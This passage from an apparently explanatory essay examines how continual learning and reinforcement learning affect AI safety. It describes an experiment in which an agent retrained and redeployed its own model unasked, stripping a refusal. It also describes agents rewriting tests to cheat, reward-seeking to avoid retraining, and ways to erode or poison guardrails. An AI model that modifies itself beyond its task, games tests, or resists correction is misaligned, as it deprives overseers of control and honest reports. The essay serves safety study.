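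CodeBot is a thought experiment, but training has produced similar side effects in real models. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that talked about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" personality. It also cites the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour can make it misbehave much more broadly. These effects came from single training runs that people started deliberately. Learning during deployment would add many more updates, most of them not chosen with safety in mind.

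### What three safeguards still guarantee

How much continual learning weakens the line between training and deployment depends on the kind of update. Updates range from plain-text notes added by an agent with fixed weights to unlimited changes in the weights themselves.

If an agent learns only by writing notes, tests run before release still apply to it with an empty memory, but they are less informative once it has collected months of notes. Developers could test it with invented notes, but realistic ones are hard to write because real notes record chains of events, such as a decision in March that failed in April and led to a workaround in May. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is cautiously optimistic that ordinary tests will be good enough for such agents. If an agent's weights change without limit, the tests guarantee something only about its starting point.

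Developers also filter training data, for instance by removing texts that would help someone build a biological weapon. According to the same essay, O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that filtering was the strongest defence against people who retrain a model to make it harmful. An agent with fixed weights can still look up the missing texts while it works, but it can absorb only a limited amount in one session, and a second filter can check whatever it writes down. An agent with changing weights could study the subject for months. Someone could also feed it the material one harmless-looking piece at a time, whereas a customer fine-tuning a model today submits the whole dataset for screening at once. Filtering might still give such an agent better habits early in training, but it would no longer keep dangerous knowledge from the agent.

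An agent that learns only by writing notes keeps its safety training, because the notes don't change its weights. But text in its context can still make it behave less safely. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that long conversations already weaken models' guardrails enough for some users to get around them. Removing the text ends the effect, so the developer can always get the safety-trained model back, but can't be sure that it behaves as trained while the text is there.

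Weight updates can overwrite safety training, and the obvious remedy is to repeat it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests adding a little character training, which aims to give a model stable values, before each release in a cycle like Cursor's. The follow-up essay *angles of attack for continual learning safety* expresses hope for character training strong enough to survive even direct fine-tuning. Repeating safety training would make it the final stage of training again, but only if the people responsible know that an update is taking place.

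### An agent that retrained its own model

They may not know. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an experiment in which an agent carried out such an update without being asked. The experiment used two copies of one open-weight model, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download. One copy powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that translated plain requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had made up. The application initially got none of its test queries right.

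The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system answer correctly. They did not mention training or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, and tools for testing, training and deployment. It identified the model as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which then powered both the application and all future copies of the agent.

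How often agents proposed fine-tuning depended strongly on the model and its surroundings. They proposed it more often when they had the weights and training tools available, and less often when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

According to Irregular, such an update could, besides fixing the fault, lead the model to absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the original source. In another demonstration, the retraining removed a refusal the model had learned earlier. Everything that ran on the shared model inherited the change, including the next coding agent.

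The set-up made this outcome fairly easy to reach. The model could not have known a made-up language, so training it was a reasonable fix. The researchers had supplied every tool needed for the training, and nobody had told the agent to leave the model alone. Many companies also rent access to a model over the internet, so their agents cannot change its weights. The experiment is therefore little guide to how often this would happen in ordinary businesses. It is also poor evidence that the agent had any interest in changing itself, since the request to fix the errors explains what it did.

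Still, the experiment shows that a system can move from fixed weights to changing weights without anyone deciding it should. Training a model and installing a new version are both normal engineering work, and an agent with permission to do each can combine them. Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may modify the model and on who evaluates and approves the result. Removing the training tools might not be enough, since *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which a model edited its own weights. Denying the agent permission to overwrite the weights in service would block both retraining and self-editing as ways to change the deployed model.

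### Testing the agent again and again

A developer can keep testing an agent as it changes. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed systems should keep learning and accepts that testing must then continue too. It cites the ride-hailing company Lyft, which alternates between policies in live use to measure the effect of each. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that developers of robots and other machines that act in the physical world repeatedly collect experience from use, train a new version offline, check it for lost skills and release it only if it passes.

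Small declines can add up unnoticed if the developer compares each version only with the one before it. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a driverless car's route through traffic, avoids this by scoring every update against the version first deployed. It also counts the individual cases that got worse, which an improved average could hide, and reports the worst stage in the series of updates. A similar benchmark for language-model agents could count the harmful requests that the first deployed version refused and the current one accepts.

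The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes making such comparisons automatic, so that an agent that moves too far from its tested state must be tested again. That requires a measure of distance that tracks dangerous changes in behaviour, and no mature one exists. An agent that learns during its tests may also learn to pass them. The slides for Chan's *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025) list cheap, fast tests without this side effect as an open problem. Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing a copy with learning switched off, but this doesn't help if the agent has learned elsewhere what a test looks like.

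Looking inside the model might make it easier to check whether updates have weakened its refusals. If researchers knew which internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after each batch of updates instead of trying thousands of prompts. They might notice the features weakening before the behaviour changed. But current methods for finding such features assume that the model doesn't change, so this remains a research aim.

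### Testing the path instead of the snapshot

Repeated tests become impractical when an agent changes often and separately for each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose studying the paths that a learning agent can take. They write z(s, t) for the agent's internal state after turn t of session s, which covers its weights, its memory and the conversation so far. Its answer to a request x comes from the probability distribution

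p(answer | z(s, t), x)

A frozen agent's z never changes, so the way it responds to request x in a test today is probably how it will respond to x next month. A learning agent may respond to the same request differently once z has changed. Nobody can usefully read z in full, so the researchers would summarise it in a profile of what the agent can do and what it tends to do, including how readily it refuses. This profile can change as the agent learns.

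Evaluators would map these paths before release by running many copies of the agent through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Some copies would get scripted requests, others would interact with simulated users, and others would choose their own next step. The evaluators would periodically pause the learning and measure the profile. They would use these records to train a monitor that predicts how an agent's profile will change, given its present state and its likely next experiences. After release, the monitor could warn the developer before an agent became dangerous.

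The scheme could fail if small differences grow quickly, as they do in weather. Suppose a small error in measuring an agent's state becomes an error of

d × e^(λt)

after time t, where d is the initial error and λ is the rate of growth. If the error doubles every week, measuring the state ten times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 3.3 weeks. A single pair of runs that split apart can reveal this problem, whereas ruling it out would require knowing how the agent behaves in every state it might reach.

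Sandbox runs might also miss entire kinds of behaviour. An agent's habits can reinforce themselves. For example, an old note may lead it to look for similar cases and write more notes like it. Even if the agent settles into harmless habits in every sandbox run, a rare series of requests might still push it into harmful ones that it keeps.

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common these problems are, and their paper is a proposal rather than a test. They want evaluators to measure this in memory systems already in use. They also want developers to choose more predictable ways of learning, such as update rules that make slightly different agents more alike over time, limits on how much an agent can learn between checks, and automatic rollback when the monitor can no longer track the agent. Most of these would restrict the agent's learning, so a developer under commercial pressure has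 some reason to skip them.

### Letting the safety rules learn too

Many agents have a guardrail, a separate model that allows or refuses their actions. A guardrail with fixed rules will often be wrong about local customs, such as which client records colleagues may share. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the guardrail's weights unchanged and gives it a memory of rules in plain language. When users report a wrong decision, a stronger model turns the report into a general rule. When similar cases have received opposite verdicts, the system writes narrower rules for each verdict.

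One mistaken report could create a bad rule, so LiSA holds a general rule back until enough evidence supports it. If s cases have supported the rule and c cases have contradicted it, then

confidence = the δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

This is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how often the rule will be right. If δ is 0.1, a rule with one supporting case and no contradictions scores 0.32, while a rule with nine supporting cases and no contradictions scores 0.79. The guardrail uses a rule only if its score passes a threshold, and a developer can set a higher threshold for rules that allow things than for rules that forbid them.

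Kim and colleagues tested the system on three sets of cases about privacy and harmful requests and compared it with ReasoningBank, an earlier system that uses general rules without waiting for evidence. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall when the guardrail wrongly allows or wrongly refuses something.

| Guardrail | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 |
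| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the confidence threshold | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Waiting for evidence made almost no difference when the reports were correct, but preserved much of the gain when a fifth of them were wrong. However, the deployment was simulated and the wrong reports were random. Someone who wanted the guardrail to permit one particular thing would send false reports only about that thing, and these could accumulate as evidence. The confidence score also doesn't guarantee the final decision, because a model still has to interpret the rules. LiSA does offer a safeguard that learns in a form people can read and leaves the original guardrail in place.

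### How much frequent snapshots preserve

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an arrangement that would keep most of the old guarantee. A company would use the agent that learns most freely mainly in-house, and release a snapshot of it as often as it could test one thoroughly. Each snapshot would take over the previous one's work. If the agent kept what it learned on the job as readable text, customers would always be using weights that had been tested, plus notes they could check or delete.

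This is a good answer for agents that learn mostly through notes, and according to the essay, such agents could plausibly do most office work. It is less convincing when updates come quickly. Cursor's cycle for Composer takes about five hours, and *Position* reports cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, the company's code-completion feature. That leaves time for automated tests but not for weeks of probing by experts in biological weapons. At that pace, a snapshot's guarantee covers only what quick tests can measure.

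The arrangement also protects customers better than it protects the company, whose own staff would work with the untested agent. And it may not last if changing the weights makes agents much more capable. Byrnes thinks inventing whole new fields of knowledge would require changing the weights, though he doubts that language models can invent such fields at all. If developers of open-weight models released agents that learned without limit, their competitors might feel pressure to do the same.

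An agent with fixed weights and no lasting memory still gets the grade "absent" for endless training. The three classes of learning system all get "partial", though some are closer to "present" than others.

| Class | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights with text memory | Partial | Learning continues, but only in notes, and deleting them restores the tested model |
| Weights updated after release | Partial, close to present | Updates can add up without a set limit, but each version stays fixed for some hours and has to pass tests before release |
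| Research prototypes | Partial | Some, such as CLaaS, load new weights into a running agent, but only in research |

Composer would move to "present" if Cursor let each update take effect immediately, without a test in between.

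## How far reward, rather than imitation, forms a model's behaviour and values

Cursor trains Composer with rewards based on its users' reactions, but the underlying model could already write code because Moonshot had trained it on an enormous amount of text. Composer's behaviour comes from both imitation and reward. The proportions matter for safety because Byrnes's worry about explicit reward functions applies to a language model only to the extent that reward formed its behaviour and values.

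### Two explanations of skilful behaviour

*Foom & Doom 2* argues that when an AI's output forms part of a skilful plan, there must be an explanation, because random output would almost never do so. For a current language model, Byrnes writes, 99 percent of the explanation is that a human would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. For a brain-like AGI, 99 percent of it is that the output belongs to a plan the AI wants to carry out, and that its past and present rewards made it want to.

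Pretraining makes a language model imitate text without any motive to do so. If the next letter in a training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. This doesn't happen in people, because hearing a word and saying it involve different signals in the brain, and no simple rule converts one into the other. People copy each other because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding after seeing an admired friend do it, but avoid it after seeing someone they despise do it. According to Byrnes, the desire to copy always comes from reward.

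This is why he finds current language models fairly reassuring. Human wishes and habits shape human writing, so a model that reproduces the writing tends to reproduce them too, and people who act kindly are not usually scheming. He has reservations because much of the training text is fiction or raw data, and because models sometimes generalise in ways that people would not, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats.

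### A count in bits

Byrnes supports the 99 percent with invented figures for one difficult mathematical proof. Each stage of training raises the chance that the model will write the proof correctly, and the size of each rise can be expressed in bits, where one bit is a doubling:

bits added = log₂(chance after the stage / chance before it)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added |
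|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Training on human preferences | 1% | 3.3 |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of 164 bits, or 95 percent. This is slightly below 99 percent, but Byrnes calls the figures a guess, and his argument would still hold at 95 percent.

The count does show that reinforcement learning alone could not have found the proof, because if each attempt had a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of success, there would never be a successful one to strengthen. After pretraining, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so reinforcement learning has successes to strengthen.

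The percentage is a weak guide to how much each stage of training matters. Most of the 156 bits come from getting from random characters to sensible mathematical prose, and that part grows with the length of the proof. If a longer proof started at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the other figures stayed the same, pretraining's share would rise to 97.5 percent, although the later training had done exactly as much as before. For someone using the model, the later stages raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to nearly a third.

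A count in bits also doesn't show which behaviour a change affects. If a model is equally likely to report its own mistake or hide it, making it hide the mistake 99 percent of the time takes slightly less than one bit. So even if reward contributed only a few percent of the bits, it could still determine how the model behaves in the cases people care about most.

### What does the scoring

Developers of language models use several kinds of reward function, and none of them closely resembles the one Byrnes describes in the brain.

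| Source of reward | What it scores | How behaviour can score well wrongly | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that runs tests or checks an answer | The result, usually as 0 or 1 | The agent rewrites the tests so that they always pass | In training |
| A preference model trained on people's choices | How much people would probably like an answer | The model finds odd text that the preference model overrates | In training |
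| A language model with a rubric or written constitution | How well the work fits the written standard | The work persuades the grader without meeting the standard | In training |
| Inborn drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem | Food when hungry, pain, company and much else | A drug triggers the reward directly | Throughout life |

Byrnes describes preference training as "a gentle thumb on the scale", which favours some of the behaviour that pretraining produced. He accepts that pushing a language model too hard towards a preference model's approval hurts nobody, because careless reinforcement learning makes the model less capable, until it just prints "bean bean bean". His worry about stronger optimisation applies to brain-like AGI, which would be incompetent if its developers kept the optimisation mild, so they would have a strong reason to optimise harder.

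Language models that grade work against a rubric complicate the contrast between reward and imitation. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reports that current training relies heavily on such graders for tasks without a checkable answer. They interpret the rubric using an understanding of language learned largely from human text. This partly answers Byrnes's fear that an AI will pursue the literal code of its reward function, because the rubric is written in ordinary words and the grader can apply some common sense. But the grader can still make mistakes, and training will reward behaviour that exploits them.

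### The pull of the starting model

Developers can keep reinforcement learning gentle by charging the model for moving away from where it started. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some request, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model favours answers that used to be rare. The number β sets the price of moving. The best possible model under this objective is

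π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term is fixed and the divergence cannot fall below zero, so the maximum comes when π equals π*.

Suppose a coding agent is given a task it can only half finish. In 90% of attempts, it submits honest work that passes half the tests and receives a reward of 0.5. In 0.1%, it cheats by rewriting the tests and receives a reward of 1. In the remaining 9.9%, it produces something useless and receives no reward.

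| | Honest | Cheating | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| Best model at β = 0.1 | 85.8% | 14.1% | 0.1% |
| Best model at β = 0.05 | 3.9% | 96.1% | under 0.1% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a mostly honest agent into one that nearly always cheats. The ratio of cheating to honesty starts at 1 to 900, and training multiplies it by exp(0.5/β), which is about 148 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.05. The two behaviours become equally common near β = 0.074. By the measure used for the proof, raising the rate of cheating from 0.1 to 96 percent takes about 10 bits, far fewer than the 156 that pretraining supplied.

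The formula gives the end point of perfect optimisation, and real training may stop well before that point. The model also has to try the cheat during training before the cheat can be rewarded. If the model makes eight attempts at each task, fewer than one task in a hundred will include a cheat, though cheats will still occur many times over a long run. Behaviour with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the starting probability.

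Developers differ greatly in how heavily they weight the penalty, β. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) set β at 0.05 for experiments on arithmetic. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed two earlier projects in dropping the penalty when comparing training methods, because it would hold back learning. These values are hard to compare across set-ups, since β matters only relative to the size of the rewards. But Byrnes's view that reward changes a model only gently rests partly on the penalty in preference training, and outcome-based training often has no penalty. For outcome-based training, he argues instead that most of the computing goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing weights.

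### Whether reward adds abilities or selects them

If reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a hundred to nine in ten, the model has become far more useful but hasn't necessarily learned anything new. Researchers look for new abilities with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

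Yue and colleagues compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after outcome-based training, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their earlier versions overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model, straight from pretraining, led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. During another training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success with many attempts. The researchers read the reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24.

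Much of the benefit of training with reward can be had even without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) aimed to draw answers from a base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so that an answer twice as likely as another would become 16 times as likely. Doing this exactly is impractical, so their program approximates it by repeatedly rewriting an answer from a random point onwards and tending to keep the versions to which the base model assigns higher probability. This generates about nine times as much text as ordinary sampling, but needs no reward or answer key.

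| Model and method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| The same model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| The same model, power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 40.6% | 13.4% |

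For the Qwen model, sampling recovered most of what reinforcement learning had added in mathematics. The programming results are weaker evidence, because the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. For Phi, reinforcement learning barely helped even in mathematics and made programming worse, so it was not very difficult for sampling to do better.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences of a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that would trigger it. They then had the base model write, and wherever the two models predicted different next words, they used the trained model to choose which type of reasoning to trigger. This combination recovered about 76 percent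 of the gap between the base model's score and the trained model's for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent for models that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions (distillation).

On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly taught the models when to use methods they already had, while distillation gave them new ones. Knowing when to check a step, for example, is a large part of being good at mathematics. The 76 percent probably overstates the base model's own ability, though, because the trained model helped it at every disagreement.

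Byrnes cites all three papers in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Other work is less favourable to him. The ProRL study of 2025 found that longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model is able to solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, help explain why shorter training often fails to do this. GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem, gives each attempt an advantage:

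advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore learns least from the problems that would extend its range.

In tests on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. The researchers then gave each model a stronger teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability, followed this with reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The result shows that a few examples can get a model past the dead zone, but the new methods came from the teacher, so a good part of the gain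 should be credited to imitation.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues could trace where methods came from more exactly because they invented an arithmetic that replaces numbers with arbitrary symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others for the unknown starting number. The researchers taught versions of a small model to work forwards, backwards, or either way at random, and then trained them on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60 percent accuracy and the backward-only ones at about 50. The models that knew both methods learned which one suited each problem and reached at least 95 percent. None of the models invented a new method, but they got better at applying the ones they knew to longer problems.

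These studies make a fairly good case that reinforcement learning mainly selects and sharpens abilities the base model already has, at least in small models on short problems. The case is harder to extend to agents. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will finish about one job in 38,000. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99.5 percent, the agent will finish 61 percent of jobs. The base model could already do every step, but at k = 256 finishing the whole job would look like a new ability. Whether to call it one is partly a matter of definition, and the 61 percent success rate matters more for safety. Yue and colleagues suggest that interaction over many turns might produce the new abilities they did not find.

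Comparisons with base models are also becoming harder to interpret. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that recent base models from several developers can solve difficult problems without examples if they get enough attempts. But its own base model went through a reasoning stage before being tested this way, so success by such a model no longer shows what a model can learn from predicting ordinary human text.

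### The growing share of reward in training

Byrnes made his 99 percent estimate in 2025, when labs' spending on reinforcement learning was still generally small, especially compared with pretraining, according to SemiAnalysis's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025). In the firm's later estimates, included in Lambert's November 2026 talk, pretraining falls from 67 percent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 7 percent in late 2026. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5 to 55 percent over the same period.

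These are shares of whole companies' computing, including experiments, and Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* reports that final training runs use only a small part of research computing. The shares therefore don't show how the training of any one model divides up. Figures for single models exist mainly for Cursor. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that a launch graphic attributed about 85 percent of that model's total computing to Cursor's own additional training. That training may not all have been reinforcement learning. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* explains that, for the previous version, Cursor first continued pretraining on a mixture heavy in code.

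A training stage's share of computing is also a poor measure of how much it shapes the model. Pretraining corrects the model after every piece of text, while outcome-based training may give a single score for hours of work. Lambert shows data from a Microsoft training run in which the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. If most of the computing in outcome-based training goes into producing such attempts, that training could use 55 percent of the total computing but account for much less than 55 percent of the learning.

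Better evidence comes from models with similar pretraining and different amounts of later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* covers figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released in December 2026. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 to 149. The test conditions varied, so small differences may not mean much, but the pattern fits OpenAI's other releases. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to later training on a single base model, GPT-4o.

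Reinforcement learning was still producing gains in late 2026. The coding company Cognition applied more of it to Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning for coding. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the extra training added 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks, including a rise from 44.2 to 50.0 percent on Cognition's own test, FrontierCode.

Pretraining still matters. According to Rush, Cursor found that better prediction of text before reinforcement learning led to better performance after it. The two stages multiply each other's effects, which is another reason to distrust any attempt to divide the credit into percentages. Still, "99 percent imitation" is a bad description of what makes the agents of late 2026 useful, even if imitation supplied nearly all the raw material. Byrnes wrote that his rule of thumb might fail if outcome-based training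 grew enough, and that people should then worry more about deception.

Reward now also shapes models indirectly. In a method that Lambert says became common in 2026, developers train several specialist models with reinforcement learning and then train one final model to match them. The last step is a form of imitation, but Byrnes's reassurance depends on models copying people, and here the final model copies other models that reward has shaped.

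### Skills and values

An agent's skills are what it can do, and its values affect which of those things it does. The research on new abilities is almost entirely about skills. Its main conclusion is that reward selects among behaviour the model already had. That is a reason to worry less about sudden new abilities, but not about values, because values are largely a matter of which behaviour gets selected. For example, a base model can write both honest and dishonest replies, so reinforcement learning could make it less honest without teaching it anything new, by making the dishonest replies more common.

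Byrnes sketches how reward might make a model ruthless. Preference training favours pleasant behaviour over incoherent or bad-tempered behaviour, but it cannot distinguish lasting pleasantness from pleasantness that would end when a good opportunity for betrayal arose, so both become more common. Outcome-based training then favours whatever succeeds, and he expects ruthless behaviour to make up a growing share. He bases this partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. Some of the cheating came from faulty training tasks that rewarded it, and developers can fix those tasks.

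A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* gives the optimists' answer, that a model which begins with human-like goals might keep them while reward makes it better at pursuing them. The penalised objective gives this some support, since honest behaviour that starts at 90 percent probability has a large advantage over cheating that starts at 0.1 percent, though this helps only while the rewards are close or the penalty is strong. If a grader reliably catches cheating and scores it at zero, the same formula makes cheating rarer than it was at the start.

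Some direct evidence shows that reward changes tendencies as well as skills. The model that kept mentioning goblins picked up the habit from rewards for a nerdy personality, and the agent in the CLaaS experiments learned to keep to its instructions under pressure. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 to adjust its communication style and how much effort it puts into a task, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. None of these cases shows an agent getting a lasting goal from its reward function, or aiming at the reward itself. Stronger evidence would come from giving copies of one base model different rewards and comparing their choices in unrelated situations where they are equally capable of either option.

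The explicit reward function therefore gets the grade "partial". Written scoring rules, or models that apply them, strongly affect what current agents can do and somewhat affect what they tend to do, but there is no good evidence that they are the main source of the agents' goals. In most products the scoring also stops at release, whereas in a brain-like AGI it would continue. Composer under live training is closer to that design because its users' reactions keep supplying rewards.

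## Whether more outcome-based reinforcement learning makes models seek reward

A coding agent that rewrites its tests so that they pass may be acting on a habit that training strengthened. It may instead have inferred that a grader will check only whether the tests pass. Or it may have some other goal, and keep its score up so that nobody retrains it. The agent's behavior is the same in all three cases, but would differ greatly between them once the tests or the grader changed.

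### Telling a habit from an aim

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, whatever the agent's reasons. A model seeks reward if it chooses actions because it expects a grader to score them well. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that each can occur without the other. The boat that spins in circles in Coast Runners hacks its reward but has no concept of a reward to seek. A coding model seeks reward without hacking it if it considers faking its test results but solves the problem honestly because it decides that a grader would probably notice the fake.

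In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use "grader" broadly to include the program that scores a model in training, the one that marks a safety test, or a monitor that watches a released model. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies by setting, since a model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but hardly at all in casual chat.

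An agent with its own long-term goals may also seek reward, but only as a means to those goals, for instance to stop its developers from modifying it. New information would affect the three kinds of agent differently.

| What drives the agent | It learns that graders now reject rewritten tests | It learns that nobody will score or monitor the task | It learns that its developers plan to retrain it |
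|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of rewriting tests | Keeps rewriting them | Keeps rewriting them | Carries on as before |
| Reward for its own sake | Stops | Has no score to aim at, so its behaviour is hard to predict | Carries on, unless resisting would raise its score |
| A long-term goal | Stops, if good scores protect the goal | Pursues the goal directly | Tries to keep the goal from changing |

Real agents will be less clear-cut than this. Separating a habit from an aim is also much easier than finding out whether an agent wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues don't try to measure the latter, because both kinds of reward-seeker do what the grader wants while a grader is present. Reading the model's reasoning may not settle the question either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost anything touching on reward by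 speculating at length about the environment's real purpose. It went through several layers of what the testers might want it to think they wanted, and its reasoning fits nearly any interpretation.

### Why training on results might favour reward-seeking

An agent can rewrite tests only where it has permission to edit them, but it can work out what the grader rewards and do that on almost any task, so training on the results of many different tasks should strengthen the second strategy more. That strategy would also be hard to remove, because a model that predicts its grader correctly scores as well as one that sincerely pursues the goal its developers intended, so training doesn't penalise it. Developers usually correct a wrongly learned goal by adding more varied tasks, but this fails if the model predicts the grader correctly on those too.

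In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes suggests that outcome-based training makes models more competent but less honest. He thinks that better training tasks, and perhaps AI help with supervision, could reduce the loss of honesty. But he doubts that they can eliminate it, because an AI could do nearly any task better by secretly copying itself and gathering resources, where that was possible. He doesn't estimate how much honesty is lost for a given gain in competence. The argument is also weaker for training environments in which such options don't exist or reliably lead to a low score.

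Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gave the best-known reply in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". He argued that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and that the agent need not want reward or even represent it. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example that goes back to Turner, a machine that grabs a piece of trash whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view. Rewards for collecting trash would strengthen the link between detecting and grabbing without making the machine want reward. Byrnes similarly expects brain-like AGI to want whatever its past rewards taught it to rate highly.

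Turner's argument shows that training with reward does not automatically make a model seek reward, but it doesn't rule out that outcome. A language model is trained on text about graders, test suites and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning about the grader is one of the patterns that reinforcement learning can strengthen. In the behavioral selection model, which Betley builds on, reasoning about reward gains influence if it goes along with high reward, as any other pattern would. The disagreement is then about quantities, such as how common this reasoning is when reinforcement learning starts and how much extra reward it earns.

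### The arithmetic of a spreading trait

Let p(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y. Let s(y) be 1 if the answer shows some trait, such as reasoning about the grader, and 0 if it does not. A training update multiplies each p(y) by some factor w(y). The average of s therefore changes from the sum of p(y)s(y) to the sum of p(y)w(y)s(y). Because the new probabilities must still add up to 1, the average of w is 1, and the difference works out as

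change in the trait = Cov(w, s)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. This is the simplest form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose the update favours answers in proportion to how far their reward r exceeds the average, so that w = 1 + η(r − average r), where η is the size of the step. If a share q of the answers has the trait, and those answers earn d more reward on average than the rest, then

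change in the trait = η × q(1 − q) × d

If a model reasons about its grader in 1 percent of attempts and earns 0.2 more reward when it does, the first update with η = 1 raises that share only to about 1.2 percent. But the growth compounds, and the share passes 50 percent after about 25 updates. With an advantage of 0.02, this would take about 230 updates. Even a slight advantage can thus make a rare trait dominant if training continues long enough.

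A trait can spread during training without causing higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training a small simulated policy in which reward depended on action quality and the trait was only correlated with that quality. Traits that correlated positively with quality spread, while those that correlated negatively declined, and the Price equation tracked both changes very closely.

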